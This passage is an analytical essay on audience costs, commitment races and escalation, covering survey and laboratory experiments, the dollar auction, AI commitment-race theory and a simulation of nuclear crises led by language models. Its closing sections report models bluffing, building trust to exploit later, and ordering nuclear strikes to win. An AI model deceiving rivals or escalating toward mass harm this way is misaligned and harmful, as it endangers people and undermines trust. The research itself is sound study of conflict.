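In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) model audience costs in a game that countries play indefinitely, and use data on disputes to estimate each country's audience costs. In their model, a country may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the peace that follows to last, but is less willing to do so if it expects another dispute soon. They also find that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it expects its firmness to make the opponent back down.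 Larger audience costs everywhere would still bring more peace, since they would discourage potential opponents too. This is consistent with the table, because the table compares audience costs with sunk costs, while Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco compare larger audience costs with smaller ones.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

History is a poor guide to the size of audience costs, because leaders who expect a severe penalty will avoid incurring it. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem by using experiments embedded in opinion surveys.

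In one of them, 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Tomz randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and political system, as well as the American interests at stake. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33 percent of those whose president stayed out. The 95 percent interval for the 16-point difference runs from 10 to 22.

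An audience cost can restrain leaders only if they expect it. In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) reports a similar experiment conducted in 2006 with 47 British members of Parliament. Among those who read about a prime minister making an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about one staying out. With so few respondents, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

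The politicians were less sure that democracies have an advantage. Forty-six percent said a democratic leader would be more likely to lose power after backing down, while 32 percent said a dictator would. Several pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong.

These experiments show that voters dislike empty threats, but not whether they dislike them enough to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare the audience cost with the political cost of going to war. That comparison matters more than whether audience costs exist. In the worked example, an irresolute defender yields if the audience cost is 6 and fights if it is 12, and a 16-point fall in approval could correspond to either value.

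Part of the fall may also be a response to the threat itself rather than to backing down. According to PoliSciData's *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that audiences penalise leaders both for threatening force and for being inconsistent. Leaders incur the first penalty whether or not they carry out the threat, so it is a sunk cost, and only the penalty for inconsistency ties their hands.

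If voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* and designed a survey experiment to test it. If they are right, audience costs can add credibility to assurances as well as threats, at least where the public can see whether the leader has kept the assurance.

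### Are leaders trapped by their threats?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 for leaders whom the public punished for not carrying out a threat, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to bind them. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", as President Jimmy Carter did after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in their earlier study of twentieth-century crises, found no threat that created a commitment its sender did not already have.

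Leaders can also explain a retreat away. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. A public that accepts such an explanation may still punish an unexcused retreat, so rivals should learn less when a leader avoids punishment this way.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is Snyder and Borghard's clearest case. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France demanded that Egyptian and Israeli forces withdraw from the canal area within 12 hours and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then accepted a ceasefire within days under American financial pressure. In September, 49 percent of Britons had opposed such an ultimatum and 34 percent had supported one. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved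 of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election.

The Suez ultimatum was not quite an empty threat, since Britain and France did attack. American pressure also gave sympathetic voters an excuse for the withdrawal. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. The polls are good evidence that voters cared more about whether the policy was wise than whether Eden had kept his word. A rival should have concluded from Suez that a British leader could safely abandon a threat the public had never wanted.

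Carter, by contrast, lost the 1980 election after failing to free the hostages. But the public had turned hawkish before he threatened military action in April 1980, and Snyder and Borghard think voters punished him for a weak policy rather than a broken threat. Slantchev thinks Fearon's conclusions do not depend on why backing down hurts a leader, which is right as far as the leader's incentives go. But if voters would have punished inaction anyway, the threat added little to the leader's commitment, and a rival who already knew the public mood would have learned little from the threat.

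Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. The course notes *Audience costs* describe his cases as great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves in public, that opponents take no notice when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev agrees with the last point for many crises but finds the first two hard to reconcile. Leaders have no reason to avoid public threats unless the threats bind them, and an opponent could hardly fail to notice threats that do. Trachtenberg's evidence also includes a counterexample. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered badly for the retreat that followed.

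The two claims can both be true, however. Leaders may avoid threats for fear of provoking the other side, as Slantchev accepts, and foreign rivals may not see a penalty that is obvious at home. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people see an opponent as more united than it is, and so underestimate the domestic pressures on its leader. During the Suez crisis, films of an anti-war rally in London seem to have reassured Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. An audience cost that the rival does not see can make it harder for a leader to back down, but it does not deter the rival.

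Sawada and colleagues find evidence in the literature for audience costs, but less evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader. Slantchev has similar doubts. If they are right, most real threats belong in the middle row of the table, where there is some bluffing and a higher risk of war than with a mobilisation.

### When no signal means strength

Sawada and colleagues propose a different way of sinking costs for governments that cannot create a large audience cost. A mobilisation normally has to be expensive because an irresolute government is free to copy it. Under their proposal, a government adopts a rule that rivals can see, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which signal it will send if it turns out to be resolute and which if it does not. The government can still choose whether to fight, but it can no longer send the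 resolute signal when it is irresolute. The two signals therefore only have to look different, and the least costly visible action is enough.

In the example, suppose that action costs 1 and the government expects to be resolute 80 percent of the time. If it acts only when it is resolute, its average cost is 0.8. If it acts only when it is irresolute, rivals learn the same thing and its average cost is 0.2. The second rule is therefore better, and a rival who sees no costly signal should infer that the government will fight. In the model, this reversal is optimal whenever the government is more than 50 percent likely to be resolute.

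The result holds only if the rule is binding. An irresolute government has to give up 1 to announce that it will yield, when it could stay quiet, pass for resolute and get 5.3 on average. If the rule weren't binding, the government would stay quiet, and rivals would learn nothing from its silence.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could provide the commitment. They point to the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to prearranged military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. But these measures respond to danger, which is easier to define than a government's resolve. It is hard to imagine a law that reliably detects how much a government cares about an island and forces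 it to reveal when it cares little. The paper's result is more useful as a warning against assuming that a quiet rival is weak.

Repetition would let rivals check whether a government follows the rule. A government that stays quiet and then yields has broken it, so its next silence should carry less weight, while one that signals weakness before yielding has kept it. As in Sartori's account of honest diplomacy, the government loses credibility because its signal was misleading, which the retreat only exposes.

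The next table compares the options when the defender is 80 percent likely to be resolute.

| Signal | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Threat with an audience cost of 6 | 11.7 | 46% |
| Ordinary mobilisation costing 5.33 | 12.5 | 27% |
| Cheap signal under a binding rule | 16.6 | 27% |
| Threat with an audience cost above 10.2 | 17.2 | 33% |

A large audience cost still gives the defender the best result. The defender incurs it only by backing down after a challenger attacks, whereas even a cheap mobilisation uses up resources whatever happens. It can also make an irresolute defender willing to fight, which money already spent cannot do. These advantages depend on its size. When rivals are already so confident of a defender's resolve that even irresolute defenders always make the threat, a slightly larger audience cost doesn't discourage any bluffing and only increases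 what bluffers lose when a challenger attacks.

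## The case that commitments on both sides are the greater danger

A large audience cost gives the defender a high average payoff in that model because only the defender can commit itself. In Chicken, both players can commit themselves, and the fifth position is that the worst outcomes occur when both do. In some crises simulated with language models, threats hastened conflict when both sides believed them.

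### Two commitments at once

Suppose each driver in the opening table has a 45 percent chance of committing first, in which case the other sees it and swerves. In the remaining 10 percent of contests, both commit before seeing the other do so. The average payoff is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1. A driver who yields every time also gets −1, so the risk of a double commitment cancels the whole benefit of sometimes committing first.

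A smaller risk can still leave both drivers worse off than if neither could commit. If in 5 percent of contests both commit before either sees the other's commitment, each driver gets −0.5 on average. Each still prefers to race, because staying out while the other commits brings −1. Without commitments, each would get −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. The same conflict between individual and joint interests exists whenever the risk is between 1 and 10 percent.

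The risk depends on how quickly each side learns of the other's commitment and how much both sides hurry. If two governments each commit at a random moment in a 30-day crisis, and each needs 36 hours to learn what the other has done, there is about a 10 percent chance that the second will commit before learning of the first's commitment. If both hurry to commit within the first ten days, the chance rises to 28 percent and the average payoff falls to −2.8.

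This danger is specific to threats. If both drivers secretly commit to swerving, they avoid a crash and each gets 0, though either could have won 1 by going straight.

### Why commitments may grow

A government whose rival no longer believes its warnings has to use stronger ones, which are usually harder to withdraw. Suppose a vague warning leaves its sender unable to retreat in 10 percent of crises, and an explicit ultimatum does so in 40 percent. If the two sides' chances are independent, neither can retreat in 1 percent of crises when both issue vague warnings, and in 16 percent when both issue ultimatums. A crash is therefore 16 times as likely when each signal is four times as binding. Signals that bluffers are unwilling to copy need not become stronger in this way.

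A player who yielded last time also has more to prove. States that fail in one dispute and then escalate the next seem to believe this. With an equal chance of committing first, a player who loses 1 by yielding should race to commit only if the risk that both commit is below 10 percent. If another retreat would raise that loss to 5, the player should race at any risk below 37.5 percent.

Commitments can also grow because earlier losses make the next step look small by comparison. In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game that isolates this effect.

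### The dollar auction

An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing. The table shows the position of the bidder who is behind when bids rise in five-cent steps.

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising by ten cents and winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 |
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
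| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 |

Once the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the auctioneer profits. Past a dollar, both bidders are certain to lose money, but the trailing bidder still does 90 cents better by raising and winning than by quitting. The raise costs another ten cents for a chance at a dollar, so it is worthwhile if the rival is more than 10 percent likely to quit. The rival then faces the same choice.

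Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at a party, when people are in high spirits and don't calculate until at least two bids are in. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), he reported that the two bidders together often paid between three and five dollars.

Perfectly rational bidders might never get into this position. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, assumed that each player has a fixed budget and knows the other's. If each has $2.50, the first player should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

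The budget is $2.50, so nobody can beat a bid of that amount. A player who has already bid $1.55 can raise to $2.50 for 95 cents more, which is worth doing to win a dollar. A player who has bid less would have to add at least a dollar, so the raise would not be worth making. A bid of $1.55 is therefore as good as $2.50, and by the same argument a bid of 60 cents is as good as $1.55. A player who opens at 60 cents wins the dollar and gains 40 cents. O'Neill concludes that the auction exploits irrationality in the bidders and is not a trap in itself.

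However, the solution is very sensitive to the players' budgets. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) gives O'Neill's general formula for the opening bid as (*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1) + 1, where *b* is the budget and *s* the prize, both counted in bidding units. "Mod" means the remainder after division. The right opening bid is 95 cents if each player has $2.85, but five cents if each has $2.90. Governments can hardly know each other's limits that precisely.

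Other analyses allow for more escalation. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed O'Neill's result for the simple game but found that in a more general version, rational players may bid against each other before settling at a common level. According to *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009), if there is no budget limit, it is not an equilibrium for both players never to bid, because a player who expects the other not to bid can buy a dollar for five cents.

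*Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) describes an equilibrium for two remaining bidders in which the lower bidder raises with probability 1 − 2*δ*/*v*, where *δ* is the size of a raise and *v* is the value of the prize. With a one-dollar prize and five-cent raises, that probability is 90 percent. Bidding would then pass a dollar in about 14 percent of the auctions that reach ten cents, but fewer than 5 percent of them would bring the auctioneer $3. Rational play can therefore produce an occasional disaster, but not the results that Shubik saw at parties.

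Spite is another possible cause of escalation. Waniek and colleagues model a player who follows O'Neill's advice against one who only wants to maximise the opponent's loss. Each has $2.50. The first player opens at 60 cents, expecting to win, but the spiteful player bids 65 cents. The first player then jumps to $1.55, again expecting to win, and the spiteful player bids $2.50. The first player loses $1.55, and the spiteful player pays $2.50 for a dollar. Both of the first player's bids would have been sensible against an opponent who cared only about money.

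In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of a similar auction, with a prize of 100 points and raises of 5. Some faced another person and others an AI trained on human play. The median pair's average price was 50 points, but 14.2 percent of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth. Prices fell over the 30 rounds in every group. Each round had a new prize, so losses from one round did not make raises in the next any cheaper. The auction is therefore a better model of one long confrontation than of a series of separate crises.

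The trap also explains only some of the bidding. Raises by people who were already ahead, and so had no loss to recover, made up 54 percent of what the typical participant added to the price. People who knew that their opponent was or might be human made more of these raises, but did not respond more often when they were behind. They may have been trying to look determined. However, most of the bids that took the price past 100 points came from people who were behind.

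Escalation can happen without the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with a failing project because of what one has already spent. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found little sign of the fallacy when OpenAI's o4-mini model made investment decisions alone, but near-universal escalation when two models deliberated as equals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in another model under any condition. A bidder without this bias can still get stuck in the dollar auction, because at each raise the bidder weighs only a future payment against a future prize.

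### More than two players

A reputation for toughness can backfire even without a crash. Ward (1987), in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, studied repeated games of Chicken, or "supergames", in which players choose whether to contribute to a shared benefit, such as security or a stable environment. Standing firm means refusing to contribute. If there are two players and one contribution is enough, a player known for refusing forces the other to contribute. With more players, the same reputation can make others give up on contributing.

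Suppose three countries need at least two contributions to a project that is worth 10 to each of them, and that contributing costs 4. Country B should contribute if the chance that exactly one of the others contributes is above 40 percent. If A is 50 percent likely to contribute and C is 30 percent likely, that chance is 50 percent, so B contributes. If A's reputation for toughness lowers A's likelihood of contributing to 10 percent, the chance of exactly one other contributor falls to 34 percent and B refuses. But if C were 70 percent likely to contribute, A's toughness would raise that chance from 50 to 66 percent. A's toughness therefore gives B more reason to contribute only if C will probably contribute.

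The same problem can arise between two players when each chooses how much to contribute. Suppose two countries, A and B, share a dike that is useless unless it is 10 metres high. The finished dike is worth 7 to each country, and each metre costs 1. If A offers to build four metres, B will build the other six. If A offers only two, B would have to pay 8 for something worth 7, so B builds nothing. Ward warns that players who apply the lesson of two-player, two-choice Chicken to such problems may fail to provide vital public goods.

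Ward's later work, *Three Men in a Boat, Two Must Row* (1990), is less alarming. It gave three players repeated chances to commit to not cooperating before the game began. After watching the others, some players who had not wanted to commit came to see it as their best choice, but relatively few of these contests before the game ended with the joint gains lost. The way players are grouped may matter more than their number. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* reports an experiment in which two teams of two cooperated considerably less than two or four individuals did, although everyone could signal their intentions before each round.

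### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the rush to commit could be especially dangerous for artificial agents. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it gives enough weight to its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

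Being first depends on what each agent knows as well as on timing. An agent gives in to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so learning more about an opponent can weaken the agent's own position. Each agent would benefit if both thought carefully before committing, but each has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

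Two agents could each commit to a division they consider fair and still make incompatible demands. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of land. A can use all of it, but B can use no more than 50 units. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has vowed to fight for 67 and B for 50, their demands add up to 117 units, which is more than the land available.

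One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. The historical record partly supports this, since leaders seldom make threats clear enough to bind themselves. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, that its commitments could be easier to verify, and that some AIs might have little fear of retaliation. These are good reasons not to use human restraint as a guide, but they do not show how often such agents would race to commit. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

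Another reply is that a superintelligent agent would find a way to avoid the danger. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. Refusing to simulate an opponent protects an agent from intimidation, but if both agents refuse, they are more likely to commit without seeing each other's commitments.

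### Conditional commitments and softer crashes

An agent could make a commitment that lapses if its opponent has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni (2026) doubts that this is enough, because an opponent who knows that the commitment will lapse can exploit it by demanding more. The argument appears in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems.

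Choosing between a conditional and an unconditional commitment is another game of Chicken. Under the opening payoffs, each driver gets 0 if both commitments lapse and both drivers swerve. If only one driver's commitment can lapse, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither can, both get −10. A compulsory waiting period before commitments take effect would reveal the clash in time, but the drivers would still have to settle who withdraws.

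A different condition works better in theory. Suppose A runs a program that swerves if B runs exactly the same program and otherwise goes straight. B gets 0 by copying it, −1 by swerving unconditionally and −10 by going straight, so B should copy it. The program combines a threat with an assurance, and both drivers swerve. But if B has already adopted a program that applies the same rule in slightly different code, neither program finds an exact match, so both drivers go straight and crash.

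A commenter on DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that smart agents could give in to threats without making threats profitable. In Chicken, A could answer a committed opponent by going straight 10 percent of the time. The opponent's average payoff from committing would then be −0.1, below the 0 each gets if both swerve. The policy would also lower A's average payoff against a committed opponent from −1 to −1.9, but deterring even one later opponent would make up the difference, provided A survived. DiGiovanni objects that an opponent may have committed before learning about the policy, expecting A to follow a different one. The objection is sound for a single encounter, but weaker when players meet often and can observe how threats have turned out.

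Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They are meant for clashes that happen anyway. DiGiovanni explains that they can reduce the costs of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. The agents make a clash less harmful but commit to bargain as if it would be as harmful as before.

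That second commitment is essential. Suppose the drivers switch to safer cars, which raise the crash payoff from −10 to −2. If each still goes straight one time in ten, the average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.02. But in the new mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time. They would then crash in 25 percent of contests, and the average payoff would fall to −0.5, which is worse for both drivers than the original −0.1.

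An agent can make a conflict less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, an additional goal whose threats it responds to just as it would to threats against what it originally valued. If a threat against the new goal is easier to carry out, an opponent will prefer to make that one, and carrying it out does less harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

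Renegotiation can also limit the damage when commitments clash. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents demand 50 and 80 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and the clash would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they keep their demands, but if they reach conflict, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if the proposals match. They might then still fight for control, but without using the device.

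Both methods depend on what the agents did earlier. The agents have to settle on the same improvement, and each must believe that the prospect of a softer conflict has not led the other to demand more. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that rushed to commit may be unable to use them. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no human alive to approve a surrogate goal.

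## What people and language models do in repeated contests

Nobody can yet observe advanced AIs bargaining over a war, so arguments about their commitments rest mostly on theory. But researchers can observe people and today's language models playing the same contest repeatedly. The experiments with people came first and test the chain-store model most directly.

### Defenders and entrants in the laboratory

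Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, recruited subjects through a Princeton University laboratory and paid them for the points they earned. Each defender met a series of entrants one at a time, four in some sessions and eight in others. Entrants knew that a defender had a one-third chance of being committed, which meant earning more by fighting than by yielding. They could see how the defender had answered every earlier challenge. An ordinary defender got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for yielding to a challenge and 70 for fighting it. Subjects played the whole series four times, and the computer redrew the defenders' types each time.

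In the model, an ordinary defender with eight entrants ahead always fights the first three, so those three stay out. After that, ordinary defenders sometimes yield, and entrants challenge about 36 percent of the time. To see where that figure comes from, suppose two entrants are left. Fighting the first loses the defender 90 points, but yielding guarantees a challenge from the second. If the fight keeps the second entrant out, the defender gains 140 points. The loss and the expected gain balance if the second entrant stays out with probability 90/140, or about 64 percent, and so challenges about 36 percent of the time. With only four entrants, a reputation is worth less, and both sides in the model randomise from the start.

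The subjects played differently. More than 80 percent of first entrants challenged in the four-entrant game, and about as many did in the eight-entrant game, where the model predicts no early challenges. Most ordinary defenders then yielded. Those facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those facing four, although they had more to gain from a reputation for fighting. Defenders who had not yet yielded fought more often in the middle rounds, and from about the third round on, most entrants did not challenge them.

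In both versions, defenders who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more than made up for it in later ones. Deterring one entrant is enough to recover the 90 points lost by fighting. The comparison may overstate the effect of fighting, because subjects chose whether to fight, and those who saw the benefit of fighting early may also have played the later rounds better.

Near the end, many ordinary defenders erred in the other direction and kept fighting until the second-to-last round, when they had little left to protect. In an earlier eight-entrant chain-store experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), whose payoffs Tingley and Walter borrowed, half of the inexperienced ordinary defenders who had not yet yielded also fought in the second-to-last round. Players may not notice this mistake because it loses them few points, and some may dislike looking weak.

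A simpler explanation for the early yielding is that nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several wrote afterwards that yielding gave the most points, which is true of a single challenge but ignores the effect on later entrants. The other defenders were not fighting for the sake of fighting, since ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time in a one-round version.

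Entrants clearly used the record, as they should according to the first position, but they had little else to go on. The defender's type stayed fixed throughout a series, entrants could see every response to a challenge, and there was no shifting military balance. The experiment shows that people learn from a retreat when it is the best evidence they have. Press could accept that and still argue that governments usually have better evidence.

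For an ordinary defender, each round has Chicken's payoffs, but the players move in turn, as in the chain-store model. A committed defender would rather fight than yield, so a round against one is not Chicken. *The 2 × 2 Game* (1976), by Anatol Rapoport, Melvin Guyer and David Gordon, includes Chicken itself among its repeated games, and the experiment that compared teams with individuals also used Chicken.

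### Threats that cost nothing

In a companion experiment, *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Tingley and Walter let each defender tell the current entrant whether it would fight. Sending the message did not reduce the defender's payoff, and no later entrant saw it. Without messages, 83 percent of entrants challenged in the first round, but only 38 percent of those who received a threat did. In theory such a threat should not deter anyone because every defender should send it, and defenders did so 91 percent of the time.

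The effect soon faded. In the second round, threats still cut the rate of challenges to untested defenders from 100 to 52 percent. From the third round on, when entrants could judge a defender by its past actions, threats no longer deterred challenges to defenders with a clean record. Once a defender had yielded, 95 percent of entrants challenged it when there were no messages and 85 percent did so despite a threat, a difference that could be due to chance. One visible retreat therefore destroyed most of a defender's credibility, much as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts.

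Threats also changed how their senders behaved. Ordinary defenders were 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first round than the same people had been without messages (p = 0.06). Tingley and Walter suggest that some people may prefer to keep their word, or that entrants can infer from a threat that its sender understands the game. Either would give entrants some reason to take threats seriously.

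The first-round result comes from only 16 entrants, all of whom had already played five series without messages. Experience could explain some of the drop, although the entrants' behaviour hardly changed during those five series. Sartori's argument about honesty implies that a retreat does more harm when it exposes a bluff. The experiment cannot test this because later entrants saw a defender's retreats but not the threats that came before them.

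### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, over 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Players could see both what a rival had announced and what it had done.

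Every turn, each side chose a public signal of what it would do and, separately, an action, both from a list of 30 options. The simulation gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. A return to the pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100 and a limited nuclear strike was 450. Both sides moved simultaneously. The side that took the more drastic action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

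The simulation differs somewhat from Chicken because its rules treated a turn as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war at once, which never happened. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model playing to win still had good reason to outdo its rival. That may be part of why no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took, returning to the pre-crisis positions, made up 7 percent of their choices. The simulation is therefore better evidence about bluffing, in which a player does less than it announced, than about giving way.

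The table leaves the three games between identical models out of the win counts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action went further than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Rivals rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
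| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Rivals rated Gemini the least trustworthy because its signals were unreliable. Claude and GPT-5.2 received similar ratings, although Claude more often exceeded its signals and GPT-5.2 more often fell short of them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it, so rivals expected it to hold back and kept pressing. Payne calls this credibility for passivity. In Chicken, a driver who credibly signals that they will swerve encourages the other to go straight.

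Payne credits Claude with cunningly building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it later. At levels below 200, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. They went further than its signals 70 percent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time above 500.

The scale may account for some of that contrast. The overall match rates count an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. All-out conventional war therefore matches an announcement of artillery exchanges across the border, which is 40 points lower. But a limited nuclear strike does not match a nuclear threat, because that single step is 100 points. The tolerance cannot explain why nearly all of Claude's mismatches at the higher levels were actions above the signal, so the pattern is probably real but less clear-cut than it looks from the percentages.

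Threats seldom worked, whichever model made them. Rivals took a milder action on the next turn after 27 percent of the 285 explicit conditional threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through, while Claude made 34 and followed through more often. Yet their success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 percent. Rivals called GPT-5.2 a bluffer in their written assessments, so its record changed what they wrote about it more than how often they backed off.

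### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when it arrived won. The average level of GPT-5.2's actions rose from 78 in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one, while Claude's and Gemini's averages barely changed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. As it began to carry out its threats, the share of "highly credible" ratings for its resolve rose from 43 to 67 percent.

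In the chain-store model, ordinary players yield as the end approaches. These deadlines had the opposite effect because the last turn decided the whole game, so a model that was behind would certainly lose if it held back. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, Regime Survival, he told them that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power, and had no such language. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. GPT-5.2's remark about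 having no future turn suggests that the deadline mattered, but doesn't show how much.

### Crying wolf

The clearest case of a threat that had lost credibility comes from a Regime Survival game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a 20-turn deadline. GPT-5.2 had often signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80).

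For turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose an all-out conventional effort (100). It cited GPT-5.2's "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and its own nuclear superiority, and concluded that its rival was bluffing. GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action. The simulation's accident rule then raised the action to all-out nuclear war (1,000), and the game ended.

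Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. Its final signal makes that doubtful, because a player planning a surprise would have announced something milder. GPT-5.2's stated reasons were that it was losing territory, expected Gemini to escalate and had to act before turn 20. Those reasons fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose last warning was true, better than they fit a planned deception.

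It is also unclear whether Gemini received that last warning in time. Payne says in one place that signals let players communicate within a turn, but in another that a rival sees them only on the following turn. If the second description is right, Gemini had stopped treating GPT-5.2's threats as credible in general but had no chance to dismiss this one.

Two other deadline games went similarly. In one, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted nothing worse than a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), which the accident rule again raised to 1,000. In the other, Claude was close to victory on the next-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won.

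When a player repeatedly fails to carry out its warnings, its rival can relax or strike first, depending on what else the rival fears. In the scenario that rewarded striking first, GPT-5.2 gave a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row. Each time it did less than it had announced, but a little more than the turn before. Gemini treated the warnings as cover for a real attack and launched all-out nuclear war on turn 4, the only time any model chose that option deliberately.

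### When both sides are credible

Payne also reports that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, which would support the fifth position. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible. They reached the nuclear options by turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7 after one side, close to defeat, escalated much further than the other.

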